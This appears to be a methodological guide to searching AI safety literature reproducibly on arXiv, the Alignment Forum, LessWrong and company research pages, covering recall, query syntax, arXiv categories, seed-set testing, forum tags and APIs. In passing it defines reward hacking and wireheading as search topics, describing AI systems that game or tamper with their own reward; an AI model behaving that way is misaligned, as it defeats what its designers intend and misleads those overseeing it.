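# Search strategies for AI safety work on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and company blogs

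## What a reproducible search is, and why these sources make it hard

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it is AI alignment, which means getting these systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. Researchers publish this work in journals and at conferences, but much of it appears first, or only, on arXiv, where authors upload papers before or without peer review; on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked web forums; or on the research pages of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. No bibliographic database covers all of these sources, so anyone who wants to know what the field has written on a question must search several sites that work differently, and then convince other people that the search was good enough.

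Readers are hardest to convince when a search finds nothing. Suppose a reviewer writes "we found no work on X". Because of that sentence, a funder may put money into X, and a doctoral student may spend three years on it. But the sentence is true whether nobody has worked on X or the search missed the work that exists.

*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, which summarizes a team's work on an early dataset of alignment texts, contains a similar ambiguity. The team was surprised to find arXiv publications decreasing in recent years. The drop could mean that researchers were writing fewer papers or that the team's collection method was missing some. The full paper, *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), describes rapid growth, and its table of sources marks a group of articles that the team added after further analysis.

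The usual remedy is a systematic search. *How do search systems impact systematic searching?* distinguishes systematic searches from other searches by their goals of exhaustiveness (high recall), transparent reporting and reproducibility.

### Recall and precision

Recall, which medical librarians usually call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant. Suppose 200 relevant items exist, and a search returns 400 items, of which 120 are relevant. Its precision is 120/400, or 30%, and its recall is 120/200, or 60%. The reviewer discards 280 irrelevant items and never sees the 80 relevant ones that the search missed. Broader terms might return 2,000 items, of which 180 are relevant. Recall then rises to 90%, precision falls to 9%, and the reviewer has five times as much to read.

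Precision depends only on the records a search returns, so a reviewer can measure it. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* that screening a random sample is enough, with 5 relevant records in 100 giving an estimate of 5%.

Recall is harder to measure, because the total number of relevant items includes ones that nobody has found yet. The 200 above is made up, and a real reviewer wouldn't know the true number. If another search finds 15 more relevant items, then the first search missed at least 15, but the number that both missed is still unknown. A reviewer can check how many papers from a known set the search finds, which gives its relative recall, but reviewers rarely report doing this. Of 100 systematic reviews from 2022 that Lagisz and colleagues sampled across disciplines, one mentioned testing its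 search string against articles it already had.

When a search finds nothing on a topic X, its recall can be used to estimate the chance that it missed existing work. If a search has 60% recall and exactly one paper on X exists, there is a 40% chance of missing it. If three papers exist and the search misses each independently, the chance of missing all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. On those assumptions, an empty result is fairly good evidence that there isn't a cluster of papers on X, but poor evidence that there isn't a single one.

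That reasoning depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably false in this field. Papers on a new topic tend to share a vocabulary, and a reviewer who doesn't know it will miss all of them. A search can have 60% recall over AI safety in general and 0% on X. Alignment researchers know this problem from their own reading. *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022) reports that one researcher wanted help finding out whether someone had already had the same idea "but with different names for everything".

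### Two senses of "reproducible"

People use "reproducible" for two properties of a search. A search has *repeatable steps* if another person can follow its description and do the same thing. It has *stable results* if doing the same thing later returns the same items. A search can have one property without the other. An exact string typed into a web search engine has repeatable steps, but the engine may return different pages tomorrow. A query run on a frozen archive would return the same items in ten years, but other people can't repeat it if the person who ran it never wrote it down.

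Many published reviews don't fully report their search steps. Lagisz and colleagues sampled 100 reviews and found that 37 printed all their final search strings, while 44 gave no string or only vague information, such as a list of keywords without the operators that joined them.

A search can be hard to reproduce even when its full search strings are published. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, started from 300 health reviews and kept the 10 that met a demanding set of reporting criteria, including a full search strategy for every database and a count of the records each search retrieved. Two information specialists, each with over 25 years of experience, then independently re-ran the searches with the original date limits. Of the 43 searches whose record counts were compared with the published ones, one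 specialist's count differed by more than 10% in 25 (58%) and the other's in 21 (49%). The specialists' counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches, although both worked from the same text. The likely causes were syntax errors, search fields and limits that the original reviewers had not disclosed, and differences in default settings between platforms.

These reviews were unusually well reported, so the typical review presumably does worse. The test was also lenient because it compared only the number of records, and two searches can each return 500 records that aren't the same ones.

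Hamilton and colleagues also repeated the first meta-analysis that each review reported (a meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate). They screened the full texts, extracted the data and redid the calculations, but they took the list of studies to screen from the original reviews, not from the re-run searches. Reassuringly, after they had resolved the discrepancies, none of the ten estimates changed direction or statistical significance. Missing one study usually makes little difference to an average, but a reported gap is wrong if the search missed even one paper on the topic, so a reviewer who reports a gap needs a better search than one who reports an average.

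Identical searches can also return different results. On 1 February 2018, a group of ecologists entered the same string into the Web of Science Core Collection, a large commercial index, and got 2,394 hits in Hangzhou, 1,571 in Fuzhou and 7,447 in Denmark. This chance finding led Pozsgai, Lövei and colleagues to set up a proper comparison, reported in *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature* (2021). Colleagues at 12 institutions in eight countries ran identical searches on a single day. PubMed (the main biomedical index) and Scopus gave consistent results everywhere, but Web of Science and Google Scholar varied in both the number of hits and the articles listed.

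If a Web of Science search can't be reproduced, the most likely cause is the licence. *A suggested data structure for transparent and repeatable reporting of bibliographic searching* explains that the Core Collection consists of one to seven databases, and that the years a user can search depend on the institution's subscription. Two people who both report searching "Web of Science" may therefore have searched different collections. Google Scholar has no well-defined collection and instead crawls the web. This matters for AI safety because a reviewer facing half a dozen awkward websites will be tempted to cover them with one general search engine.

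### What a bibliographic database supplies

A bibliographic database is a maintained list of records, each describing one publication using the same set of fields. Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier owns, is a typical large one. A Scopus record gives the authors and their affiliations, the title, year, source, volume and pages, the document type, a citation count, the DOI (an identifier that publishers assign to an article) and the EID (Scopus's own identifier).

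Most of what makes a search checkable depends on the database having a closed list of records, uniform fields and stable identifiers. Because the list is closed, an empty result in Scopus means that no record there matched the search string on that date. Uniform fields let a reviewer search only titles and abstracts for a phrase, or keep only papers from 2024, and expect the restriction to apply to every record. Stable identifiers let someone compare two runs of a search item by item and catch duplicates.

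PubMed indexes papers under subject headings from a fixed list, so a search on the heading "Myocardial Infarction" finds papers on heart attacks whatever words they use. AI safety outlets share no such list, so a reviewer has to guess which synonyms to search for.

A search of a closed list can find only what the list includes. The *Scopus Content Coverage Guide* gives a total of more than 90.6 million records, and a page from IUB Library, a university library, gives a higher total of 102.6 million, including 2.8 million preprints (papers that their authors circulate before peer review). But Scopus takes its content from publishers, and an independent board decides which sources to admit. Forum posts and company blog posts have no publisher in that sense, so a reviewer shouldn't expect to find them there.

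### The three kinds of source

**arXiv** takes papers from researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields. University groups, company laboratories and independent researchers upload AI safety papers to it. Moderators check that each submission is a scholarly paper on a suitable subject, but they do not peer-review it. Most of the papers look like conference papers, because many of them are or soon will be. Each paper has a lasting identifier, a submission date and at least one subject category, and its authors can replace it with a new version at any time. arXiv has no category for AI safety, so these papers are listed among many thousands of others under headings such as machine learning, artificial intelligence, and computers and society.

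**The Alignment Forum and LessWrong** share software and much of their content. Anyone can register and post on LessWrong, a public discussion site. The Alignment Forum restricts posting to approved members, whose posts there also appear on LessWrong. The posts include finished technical results, research plans, unfinished arguments and summaries of papers that are also on arXiv. Authors often sign with a username. For example, the survey quoted above is listed on a third site, the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username "jacquesthibs", so a search of the author field for his surname, Thibodeau, would miss it. The survey's results are also on LessWrong at a different address, so a reviewer who collects posts from both sites will count them twice unless somebody notices the duplicate.

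The same survey is the source of a claim, still in circulation, that about half of alignment researchers use the Alignment Forum as their main outlet. The team launched it in March 2022, and jacquesthibs published the results that December. It had 22 respondents, some of whom skipped questions, and about half of those who answered this one named the Alignment Forum as their primary platform. Even if all 22 had answered and had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around one half would run from roughly 31% to 69%. The sample wasn't random, and the team had advertised the survey on the Alignment Forum itself, which would tend to push the figure up. The team said afterwards that it would have preferred more responses. The finding is good evidence that in 2022 a review that skipped the forum would have missed the main outlet of some active researchers. It is weak evidence of what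 share of the field they made up, and it doesn't show how researchers publish in 2026.

**Company research pages** carry paper announcements, technical reports, shorter research notes, and system cards, which describe how the company tested a new model. Employees write these, sometimes with outside collaborators. Some items are also on arXiv, and some exist nowhere else. One company may keep several sites. Anthropic, for example, publishes interpretability work on the Transformer Circuits Thread and other alignment work on a separate blog. Companies share no common format, and each decides for itself what counts as research and how long a page stays up.

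A reviewer can put the same four questions to each of these.

| | Can everything be listed? | Can it be filtered by date? | Are the fields reliable? | Will a query return the same result next year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **arXiv** | Yes, by program | Yes | Mostly; authors propose the categories, and none is for AI safety | Nearly; new versions can change titles and abstracts |
| **Alignment Forum and LessWrong** | Yes, by program, except for posts that authors have withdrawn | Yes | Dates yes; author names and topic tags are uneven | Not guaranteed; authors edit and withdraw posts, and users change tags |
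| **Company pages** | Only site by site, with no way to confirm the list is complete | Sometimes, and often by hand | No common fields | No; the company can edit, move or remove a page |

The good scores for arXiv and the forums have shaped what people study. *Understanding AI alignment research* collected texts from many kinds of source, including personal blogs and wikis, but concentrated its analysis on arXiv and the Alignment Forum, partly because they hold much of the published research and partly because their consistent structure allowed automated analysis. This choice is practical, but it can exclude work on messier sites from a picture of the field for reasons unrelated to the work's importance.

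The answers in the last column fall short for different reasons, which call for different fixes. All these sources grow, but if items carry dates, a reviewer who repeats a search from March can discard whatever appeared after March. Edits and deletions are worse, because a date filter won't bring back a post that its author has withdrawn or find a paper whose new abstract has dropped the phrase that used to match. To show later what the search returned, the reviewer needs a snapshot (a dated copy of the results or of the source itself) taken on the day of the search.

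## Querying arXiv: search strings from three studies

arXiv is the easiest of the three kinds of source to search with an ordinary search string, because its records have uniform fields and dates. But it has two search systems, a web form for people and an API through which programs send queries. They behave differently enough that another reviewer couldn't repeat a search described only as "we searched arXiv".

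### The web form and the API

The arXiv help page *Finding Articles* says that a person using a browser can list every paper in a category for a given month, type words from titles, abstracts or author names into a search box, or fill in an advanced form. The advanced form automatically joins its rows with AND, as Open Education Alberta's *Searching Preprint Servers* points out, so a reviewer who types one synonym per row gets only the papers that contain all of them. The University of Illinois Library says that arXiv's search accepts the wildcards `?` for one character and `*` for any number, as long as the wildcard doesn't come first.

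In the API, a prefix before each term specifies the field to search: `ti:` for title, `abs:` for abstract, `au:` for author, `co:` for the author's comments, `jr:` for journal reference, `rn:` for report number and `cat:` for category. The prefix `all:` searches all of these fields, but not the body of the paper. The operators are AND, OR and ANDNOT. Parentheses group terms, and double quotes mark a phrase. For example, `ti:"AI safety" ANDNOT cat:cs.CY` finds papers with "AI safety" in the title that aren't in the category for computers and society.

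Some of the API's defaults can spoil a search. It returns ten results unless the query sets a higher limit. A reviewer can request up to 30,000, in slices of at most 2,000, and has to split anything larger, for example by year. The API sorts results by relevance by default, whereas the web form puts the newest first. If a request contains a malformed identifier, the API returns a list with one entry, titled "Error", and a total of 1, so a script that reads only the total will log one paper.

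Date limits need similar care. rOpenSci, which publishes research software for the R language, gives the syntax for a single day as `submittedDate:[199701010000 TO 199701012400]`. If the reviewer omits the hours, arXiv uses the earliest time that matches the date. In one test, the range from 19920101 to 19921231 returned 3,182 papers, while 1992 to 1993 returned 3,190. The eight missing papers were presumably submitted on 31 December.

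The filter also uses the date an author submitted a paper, which can be well before anyone else could read it. Hashimoto (2023), in *Filtering for the daily announced papers*, noted that this gives the wrong answer for papers that arXiv puts on hold. Suppose an author submits a paper on 30 March and arXiv announces it on 6 April. A search on 1 April for papers submitted by 31 March misses it, but the same search in May finds it. Repeating a search with its original date limit can therefore turn up papers that the first reviewer could not have found. This has no easy fix, because the search API has no convenient way to query a day's new papers, as a member of arXiv's staff told Dona (2022) in *Quick question on the new papers*.

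Each API result gives two dates, one for the first version of the paper and one for the version returned, but the second can be misleading. Rutar (2025), in *API Response has incorrect "updated" date*, reported a paper whose second date was in September although its authors had posted the latest version in January. arXiv's staff thought a change to the journal reference was the likely cause. In the same discussion, another user described a query for the three newest papers in quantum physics that had worked one day and returned papers from 2020 the next. Staff reported the sorting fixed on 14 November 2025. Before then, a reviewer who asked for only the newest 200 matches could have missed recent papers, which downloading every match and sorting them afterwards would have avoided.

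The arXiv API may change. Writing for arXiv in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, Maltzan (2026) told users that heavy use was straining the servers, and that arXiv planned to replace the platform at some point and would probably introduce access keys.

The best way to get stable results is to search a saved copy of arXiv's metadata. arXiv offers the metadata of all its papers for bulk download, updated daily, through a protocol called OAI-PMH. A reviewer who keeps a dated copy can run any search pattern on it, including truncation. This takes some programming, but not much more than a careful API search.

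### No category means "AI safety"

AI safety papers fall mainly into six of the categories in *Category Taxonomy*, arXiv's list of subjects and their definitions. The examples in the last column below are based on those definitions and don't come from arXiv.

| Category | What it covers | Safety work a reviewer might find there |
|---|---|---|
| cs.AI | Artificial intelligence, except vision, robotics, machine learning, multi-agent systems and language | Planning by AI agents; reasoning about goals |
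| cs.LG | All aspects of machine learning, including robustness, explanation and fairness | Interpretability; systems that exploit flaws in their reward |
| cs.CL | Natural language processing | Training and testing language models to refuse harmful requests |
| cs.CY | Social impact, computer ethics, public policy and law | AI governance; classifications of risk |
| cs.CR | Cryptography and security | Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards; tampering with training data |
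| stat.ML | Machine learning as a branch of statistics | Behaviour on data unlike the training data |

The name cs.AI can mislead newcomers because the category excludes machine learning and language, which are covered by other categories. A paper about making a language model safer may belong in cs.LG or cs.CL, and it appears under cs.AI only if someone adds that category too.

Authors can do this by cross-listing, which means adding a paper to categories beyond its primary one. *Crosslisting articles*, another arXiv help page, advises that more than one or two cross-lists are rarely appropriate. Moderators can remove bad cross-lists or change a paper's primary category. A paper on prompts that defeat safeguards could therefore have cs.CR as its primary category and cs.CL as its only cross-list, and a search limited to cs.AI would miss it.

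A category filter can narrow a search string but can't replace it, because most papers in the six categories are ordinary machine learning. Each record lists all of a paper's categories and marks the primary one, so a reviewer who counts papers by category should also state whether the totals include cross-listed papers.

### Three published sets of terms

The choice of words then does most of the work, and three published studies chose very differently.

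In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used a separate query for each of 13 topics to measure how the field grew between 1985 and 2019. The general query is `"AI safety" OR "safe AI"`. For adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), they used only the phrase "adversarial examples". For corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off), they used `"AI" AND ("interruptibility" OR "corrigibility") AND "risk"`. They ran the queries on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, searching all fields for every topic except privacy. They didn't query arXiv directly.

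The team adjusted each query on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of its results were on topic. They called this share "purity", which librarians would call precision. They report no similar check on recall, and the adjustments probably made some queries miss relevant papers. The query for value alignment requires the word "ethics", so it misses technical papers on learning what people want from their choices unless they use that word. The team dropped verifiability from the study because they couldn't find a query that gave precise enough results.

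The queries also differ in breadth, which matters when Juric and colleagues compare the topics. Their explainability query matches any record that contains "explainable" along with "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Their corrigibility query requires a rare word and two common ones. They conclude that interpretability, together with explainable AI, was the biggest source of the field's growth, and that interruptibility got much less attention. That may well be true, but the queries could account for part of the gap. Among journals publishing technical AI safety work, they rank *Expert Systems with Applications* first, with 249 articles, and 929 records in their results carry the keyword "fuzzy systems". Few people on the Alignment Forum would consider this work part of their field. The study lists over- and underestimation due to the queries among its limitations.

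*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of risks collected from existing classifications. Its search had a narrower aim, to find documents that propose a framework or taxonomy of AI risks, so the string requires a term for AI, a term for a type of document and a term for danger. The researchers say they chose the terms through repeated trials, to balance sensitivity against specificity (the share of irrelevant items that a search leaves out). On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, then used what they call the same string to search arXiv and six other preprint servers.

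The search string uses only common words. A review of AI methods for predicting heart-attack risk satisfies all three of its requirements, so the string must return many medical papers. The team used machine-learning software to help with the screening. The article's description of the search terms includes "overview", but the printed string doesn't.

The third and shortest set of search strings comes from the Shallow Review, an annual map of technical AI safety research. *Methodology*, the page that documents its 2025 edition, lists as one source all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. The search includes "steerability" because some academics use it to mean much the same thing as alignment. The page later describes a scrape of arXiv for the word "alignment" alone, but doesn't explain how these two very different searches are related.

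Three phrases can't cover a field this varied, but the Shallow Review also included every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. Searching by author doesn't require guessing which words a paper uses, though it misses papers by newcomers.

### Translating the Repository's string for arXiv

Slattery and colleagues give their search string in Scopus syntax, which arXiv doesn't support, so the team must have adapted it. A reviewer repeating the search has to adapt it too, and several of the choices involved affect which papers the search returns.

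The Scopus version opens with `TITLE-ABS-KEY`, which applies everything in the brackets to titles, abstracts and keywords. Its first group is `"artificial intelligence" OR ai OR "artificial general intelligence" OR agi`. The second is `framework OR taxonom* OR review`, and the third is `risk OR harm OR hazard`, with AND between the groups. A last clause keeps only documents in English. In the API's syntax, with a date limit added to match the original search, it becomes:

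```
(ti:"artificial intelligence" OR abs:"artificial intelligence"
 OR ti:ai OR abs:ai
 OR ti:"artificial general intelligence"
 OR abs:"artificial general intelligence"
 OR ti:agi OR abs:agi)
AND
(ti:framework OR abs:framework
 OR ti:taxonomy OR abs:taxonomy
 OR ti:taxonomies OR abs:taxonomies
 OR ti:taxonomic OR abs:taxonomic
 OR ti:review OR abs:review)
AND
(ti:risk OR abs:risk OR ti:harm OR abs:harm
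 OR ti:hazard OR abs:hazard)
AND submittedDate:[199101010000 TO 202404042400]
```

**Fields.** The API has no prefix for "title or abstract", so every term appears twice. Writing the whole string once for titles and once for abstracts, joined by OR, would save space, but it would miss papers whose terms are split between the two fields, such as one with "taxonomy" only in its title and "risk" only in its abstract. Using `all:` is shorter still, but it also searches other fields and returns irrelevant papers. For example, `all:ai` can match an author with the Chinese surname Ai, and `all:review` can match a journal whose name begins with *Annual Review of*. arXiv also has no keyword field, so the translated string misses any paper that Scopus would have matched only on a keyword.

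On Scopus, the truncated term `taxonom*` matches every word that begins with those letters. arXiv's web form also accepts the asterisk, but arXiv documents no wildcard for the API's text fields, so the version above lists three forms of the word. It would miss a paper that uses only "taxonomical", which is a small loss. Plurals could matter more. The original has "risk" and "harm" without asterisks, and whether they match "risks" and "harms" depends on how each system handles word endings. A reviewer can check by running `ti:risk` and `ti:risks` separately and comparing the results. If they differ, the string should include the plurals.

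**Language.** The API has no language field, so the reviewer drops the English-only clause and removes papers in other languages during screening. This hardly matters for newer papers, because Physics Today (2026) reports that since 11 February 2026 arXiv has required every submission to be in English or include a full English translation.

The last line excludes papers submitted after 4 April 2024, but it can't recreate what arXiv held that day. The search may now match papers that were on hold then or whose authors have since rewritten their abstracts.

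Two competent reviewers could settle these points differently and both report using the Repository's string, so the write-up needs to include the arXiv version as well as the Scopus one.

### False hits and silent misses

Slattery and colleagues observe that people writing about AI risk use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. A keyword search can therefore return irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones.

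A search term with several meanings returns false hits. The Shallow Review's scrape for "alignment" brought in papers on sequence indexing, because in genetics "alignment" means lining up strings of DNA or protein to compare them. The team had to filter these out. This takes time, but reviewers can easily spot such papers and tell why the search returned them.

The obvious ways to remove genetics papers from the results can be worse than leaving them in. Adding `ANDNOT abs:sequence` would remove much of the genetics, but also any alignment paper whose abstract mentions a sequence of actions or words. Replacing "alignment" with the phrase "AI alignment" gives cleaner results, but doesn't match "aligning language models", "value alignment" or "aligned AI". Excluding arXiv's biology categories is probably the safest of these options, since few alignment papers are in them.

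Silent misses are worse because nothing in the results points to them. They happen when a relevant paper uses none of the reviewer's words, and they get more common as a string ages. None of the 13 queries from 2020 mentions language models. The query for reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, requires the term "AI", so it can miss a paper that uses "language model" throughout. The Repository's string also omits "large language models", even though its included documents named that type of AI most often (13 of 74). On Scopus, a keyword such as "artificial intelligence" might still bring up such a paper, but arXiv has no keywords.

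New topics also bring new names. The 2025 Shallow Review added sections on "model specs" (documents setting out how a model should behave), "character training" and "representation geometry", none of which appear in the 2020 table. The table does include "friendly AI" and "wireheading", once common names for an AI system with good goals and for one that tampers with its own reward. A reviewer covering 2010 to 2026 needs both the older and newer terms. An old string reused unchanged finds fewer papers as authors switch to newer words, which makes the topic seem to be in decline.

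### Testing the string on a seed set

The best protection against silent misses is to try the string on a seed set, a list of papers the reviewer already knows to be relevant. Here is a small example, using six arXiv papers that Juric and colleagues cite and the Shallow Review's three phrases. Three of the papers match on their titles: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and *AI safety via debate*. The other three do not:

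- *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*
- *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*
- *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*

Relative recall on titles alone is 3/6, or 50%. Searching abstracts as well might raise it. These six papers show that a central paper's title can easily omit the field's name. They don't measure how well the Shallow Review did in 2025, because they were hand-picked and date from before 2020, and the review also searched by author.

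The API makes the full test easy. A query can include a list of paper identifiers alongside a search string, and arXiv then returns only the listed papers that match the string. The reviewer enters the whole seed set and calculates relative recall from the results.

The reviewer reads the titles and abstracts of the papers that the search missed, looks for words that other papers on the topic might share, and adds the promising ones to the string. In the example above, "agent alignment" and "learned optimization" are candidates, while "weak experts" is probably too particular to one paper. To see what a new term contributes, the reviewer runs `(new term) ANDNOT (old string)`, which returns only papers that the old string missed, and screens a sample. If 30 in 100 are relevant, the term is worth keeping. If only 1 in 100 is relevant, the decision depends on how much reading the reviewer has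 time to do and whether the review will report a gap.

Repeating this will eventually produce a string that finds every seed, but only because the reviewer kept revising it to do so, which is little evidence that it will find other relevant papers. A better method is to split the seed set at random before starting, revise the string on one half, and test it once on the other half at the end. If the final string finds 38 of 40 papers in the first half and 26 of 40 in the second, 65% is the better estimate of the share of relevant papers it finds.

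Even that figure depends on where the seeds came from. Papers the reviewer found with an earlier version of the search string will match again, so the seeds should come from reference lists, colleagues' suggestions or reading. Famous papers are poor seeds on their own, because later authors copy their vocabulary. The set should also include recent papers and papers by people outside the reviewer's own circle, who are most likely to use a different name for the same idea.

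## Searching the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

Neither forum accepts search strings like arXiv's. A reviewer can use a search box, topic tags, outside search engines and two interfaces for programs, and each misses different posts. Knowing how the two sites share their content is a useful first step.

### One database behind two sites

The team behind LessWrong also runs the Alignment Forum, and both sites use the same database. Posts and comments on the Alignment Forum automatically appear on LessWrong, and according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, members can also promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. A search of LessWrong should therefore cover both sites, while the Alignment Forum contains only a small part of what is on LessWrong.

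The Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members according to its FAQ, which dates from 2021. Members can post without review. Anyone else can submit a post, which appears on LessWrong immediately and is accepted or rejected for the Alignment Forum within three days. Rejected posts stay on LessWrong. In a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator wrote that the team accepts almost no membership applications and usually decides for itself whom to invite.

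The Alignment Forum is a selection of alignment posts, and a good post by a newcomer may never appear there because no member noticed it. A reviewer who wants to report a gap in the research should search all of LessWrong. The selection can also grow later, because authors can ask the team to consider a post already on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's list of posts from 2025 may be longer in 2027 than it was at the end of 2025.

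Reviewers covering years before the Alignment Forum's launch may also want to search its predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page identifies this predecessor and dates the official launch to 29 October 2018.

Matching post IDs is an easy way to remove duplicates between the two sites. Each post's ID, a string of 17 letters and digits in its web address, is the same on both sites. Matching on IDs is safer than matching on titles, which authors can edit.

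Other duplicates take more work to find. The EA Forum has its own database, so a post that appears on both it and LessWrong has two unrelated IDs, and the reviewer has to compare titles, authors and dates. LessWrong also has link posts, which point to a page elsewhere. If that page is an arXiv paper, the reviewer can compare the link with the arXiv results to see whether they already have it. Some posts summarize a paper without being link posts, and the reviewer has to read them to notice. Whether to drop such a post depends on the review, since its comments may contain objections that aren't in the paper.

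### The search box

LessWrong's FAQ gives no rule for how the search box orders its results, although the site does explain that its front page puts new posts and posts with high karma (a score based on readers' votes) first. A reviewer who reads only the first 50 of several hundred results therefore can't say why those 50 came first. A programmer could look for the rule in the site's open-source code, but would need the version that was running on the day of the search.

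The EA Forum's search features suggest what LessWrong's search box can do, because the EA Forum long ran on LessWrong's code, *Forum Magnum*. In 2022 the EA Forum added filters for date and topic, quotation marks for exact phrases, and a minus sign for excluding a word. It later added sorting by relevance, karma or date (*Forum feature update*). LessWrong may differ, so a reviewer should check, for example by searching for a phrase with and without quotation marks and comparing the results.

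Search on the EA Forum can also change suddenly. When its developers replaced the search software, quotation marks stopped working. Etherington, one of the developers, expected a fix within a day or two and suggested using Google until then. Anyone who searched for an exact phrase that week got the wrong results, and readers of a write-up saying only "we searched the forum for this phrase" could not tell. On another occasion, a user complained that a search for "united nations" returned results showing only the word "nations". Staff replied that phrase searching with quotation marks did work, but the extracts under each title highlighted the wrong text. A reviewer who screens from these extracts may throw out relevant posts.

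Etherington (2026) announced in *EA Forum Update* that the EA Forum was moving to a new codebase, so the forum will be a poorer guide from now on.

The LessWrong user DPiepgrass asked for a way to search within a single author's posts. Author pages partly make up for the lack of this feature, since they list everything a person has posted, with the same sorting and filtering options as the page of all posts. This makes it practical to go through known researchers' posts one by one, as the Shallow Review does for papers.

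### Tags

Each tag on LessWrong has a page listing the posts that carry it. Readers create and apply the tags, unlike PubMed's subject headings, which come from a fixed list.

According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, any user can apply a tag to any post. Applying a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant. Other users can vote for or against it, and the post keeps the tag as long as the total is above zero. Users with more karma have stronger votes. The LessWrong team reviews new tags and can rename, split or delete them.

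The tag pages are incomplete by design. LessWrong tells taggers to think of a tag page as a curated list and that "Not every post should get tagged." Taggers can leave out low-quality posts and those that touch on the topic only in passing. During an early push to tag old posts, the progress bar on the front page counted only the 4,735 posts with at least 25 karma, so less popular posts may well have stayed untagged. On the EA Forum, which has a similar system, *Please tag your posts* complains of hours often spent searching for highly relevant posts that nobody had tagged.

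LessWrong also advises that a topic should have about three high-quality posts, preferably by at least two authors, before anyone creates a tag for it. This makes tags nearly useless for confirming that nobody has written about a topic. If only one person has, there is probably no tag, and a reviewer searching by tag will miss that person's work.

Tag pages sort posts by relevance score by default, which LessWrong's *Quick guide to tagging* defines as a mixture of how well the tag applies and how good and important the post is. A relevant post can therefore appear low on the page because voters thought less of it. A reviewer should read to the end of the list and follow the links to related tags, which taggers are supposed to include in each tag's description.

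The exception is a handful of broad "core" tags, including AI. LessWrong aims to apply these to every post that fits, but it tells volunteers not to worry about adding them to old posts. The AI tag is probably the most complete of the relevant tags, but it covers far more than safety.

### Outside search engines

Adding `site:alignmentforum.org` to a Google query restricts the results to that site. This can find words that the forum's own search box handles badly, but it searches only what Google has stored, which for Alignment Forum pages isn't always the text of the post.

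One crawled copy of *How to (not) do a literature review*, an Alignment Forum post, contains only the title, a login link and a notice to turn on JavaScript, the code that a browser runs to build the page. A search engine that held only this copy could find the post only by the words in its title.

A crawled copy of the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ has most of the text but is missing several bulleted lists, including the one that explains cross-posting. Searching that copy for "automatically cross-posted" would fail, even though the phrase is on the live page. GreaterWrong, an alternative site that shows the same posts, also has the FAQ, and a crawled copy from there includes the cross-posting list.

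These copies show that a crawler can record a page as present while missing some or all of its text, which makes an empty search result hard to interpret. There are too few of them to show how common the problem is, and a large search engine may well hold better copies. Crawlers may also miss a post entirely. The EA Forum, for instance, blocks them from its page of all posts because they would slow the site down by loading the whole list.

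A reviewer can test how well a search engine covers the Alignment Forum in half an hour. The reviewer picks 20 known posts of different ages, copies an unusual sentence from the middle of each, and searches for it in quotation marks with results restricted to that site. If the engine finds 13 of the 20, it has the full text of roughly two-thirds of such posts, so an empty result for a new topic is weak evidence that no posts cover it. Repeating the test on LessWrong and GreaterWrong shows which of the three sites the engine covers best. Searching all three will return some posts three times.

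### The GraphQL interface

A program can get posts from the database through GraphQL, a query language in which the user lists the fields to return. The *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how. The user picks a type of item, such as posts or comments, and then a "view", which is a ready-made combination of a filter and a sort order. Users can't write their own filters. If they don't choose a view, the server applies a default one.

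GraphQL works well for collecting every post from a period so that the reviewer can search the collection afterwards. *Understanding AI alignment research* collected forum posts in bulk in 2022 before analysing them. GraphQL doesn't search the text of posts. According to the tutorial, the search box used a separate service, which was Algolia at the time.

A query for one month of LessWrong posts looks something like this:

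```
{
  posts(input: {
    terms: {
      view: "new"
      after: "2025-01-01"
      before: "2025-02-01"
      limit: 3000
      meta: null
    }
  }) {
    results {
      _id
      title
      postedAt
      url
      baseScore
      user { username }
      tags { name }
    }
  }
}
```

The tutorial's details may be out of date. Its author commented seven years later that many things had changed. A reviewer can use LessWrong's interactive page to look up the current fields and test a query before putting it into a program.

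People who downloaded the EA Forum this way ran into problems that a reviewer of LessWrong should expect too. One script requested posts in batches, each time skipping the ones it already had, and eventually failed because the code the two forums share rejects any request to skip more than 2,000 items. The query above includes dates because requesting one period at a time avoids this problem. But someone who tried the same method on comments found that the server seemed to ignore the date limits.

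The first problem produces an error message, but the second can go unnoticed, so it's worth counting the results and checking their earliest and latest dates. If a query with a limit of 3,000 returns exactly 3,000 posts, there are probably more, and the period should be split into shorter ones. The revised EA Forum script used that limit for its first period, from 1960 to the end of 2018. LessWrong has far more old posts, so the same request there would almost certainly have missed some.

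### The plain-text API

In 2026 LessWrong documented a simpler interface, which it designed with AI agents in mind. It returns pages as Markdown, which is plain text with light formatting, so a reviewer can read the results without writing much code. The routes that matter most for a search are:

- `/api/search?search=...`, which runs a search;
- `/api/tag/[slug]`, which returns a tag page (the slug is the tag's name as it appears in its web address);
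- `/api/post/[id]`, which returns one post, and `/api/post/[id]/comments`, which returns the discussion under it;
- `/api/user/[slug]`, which returns an author's page.

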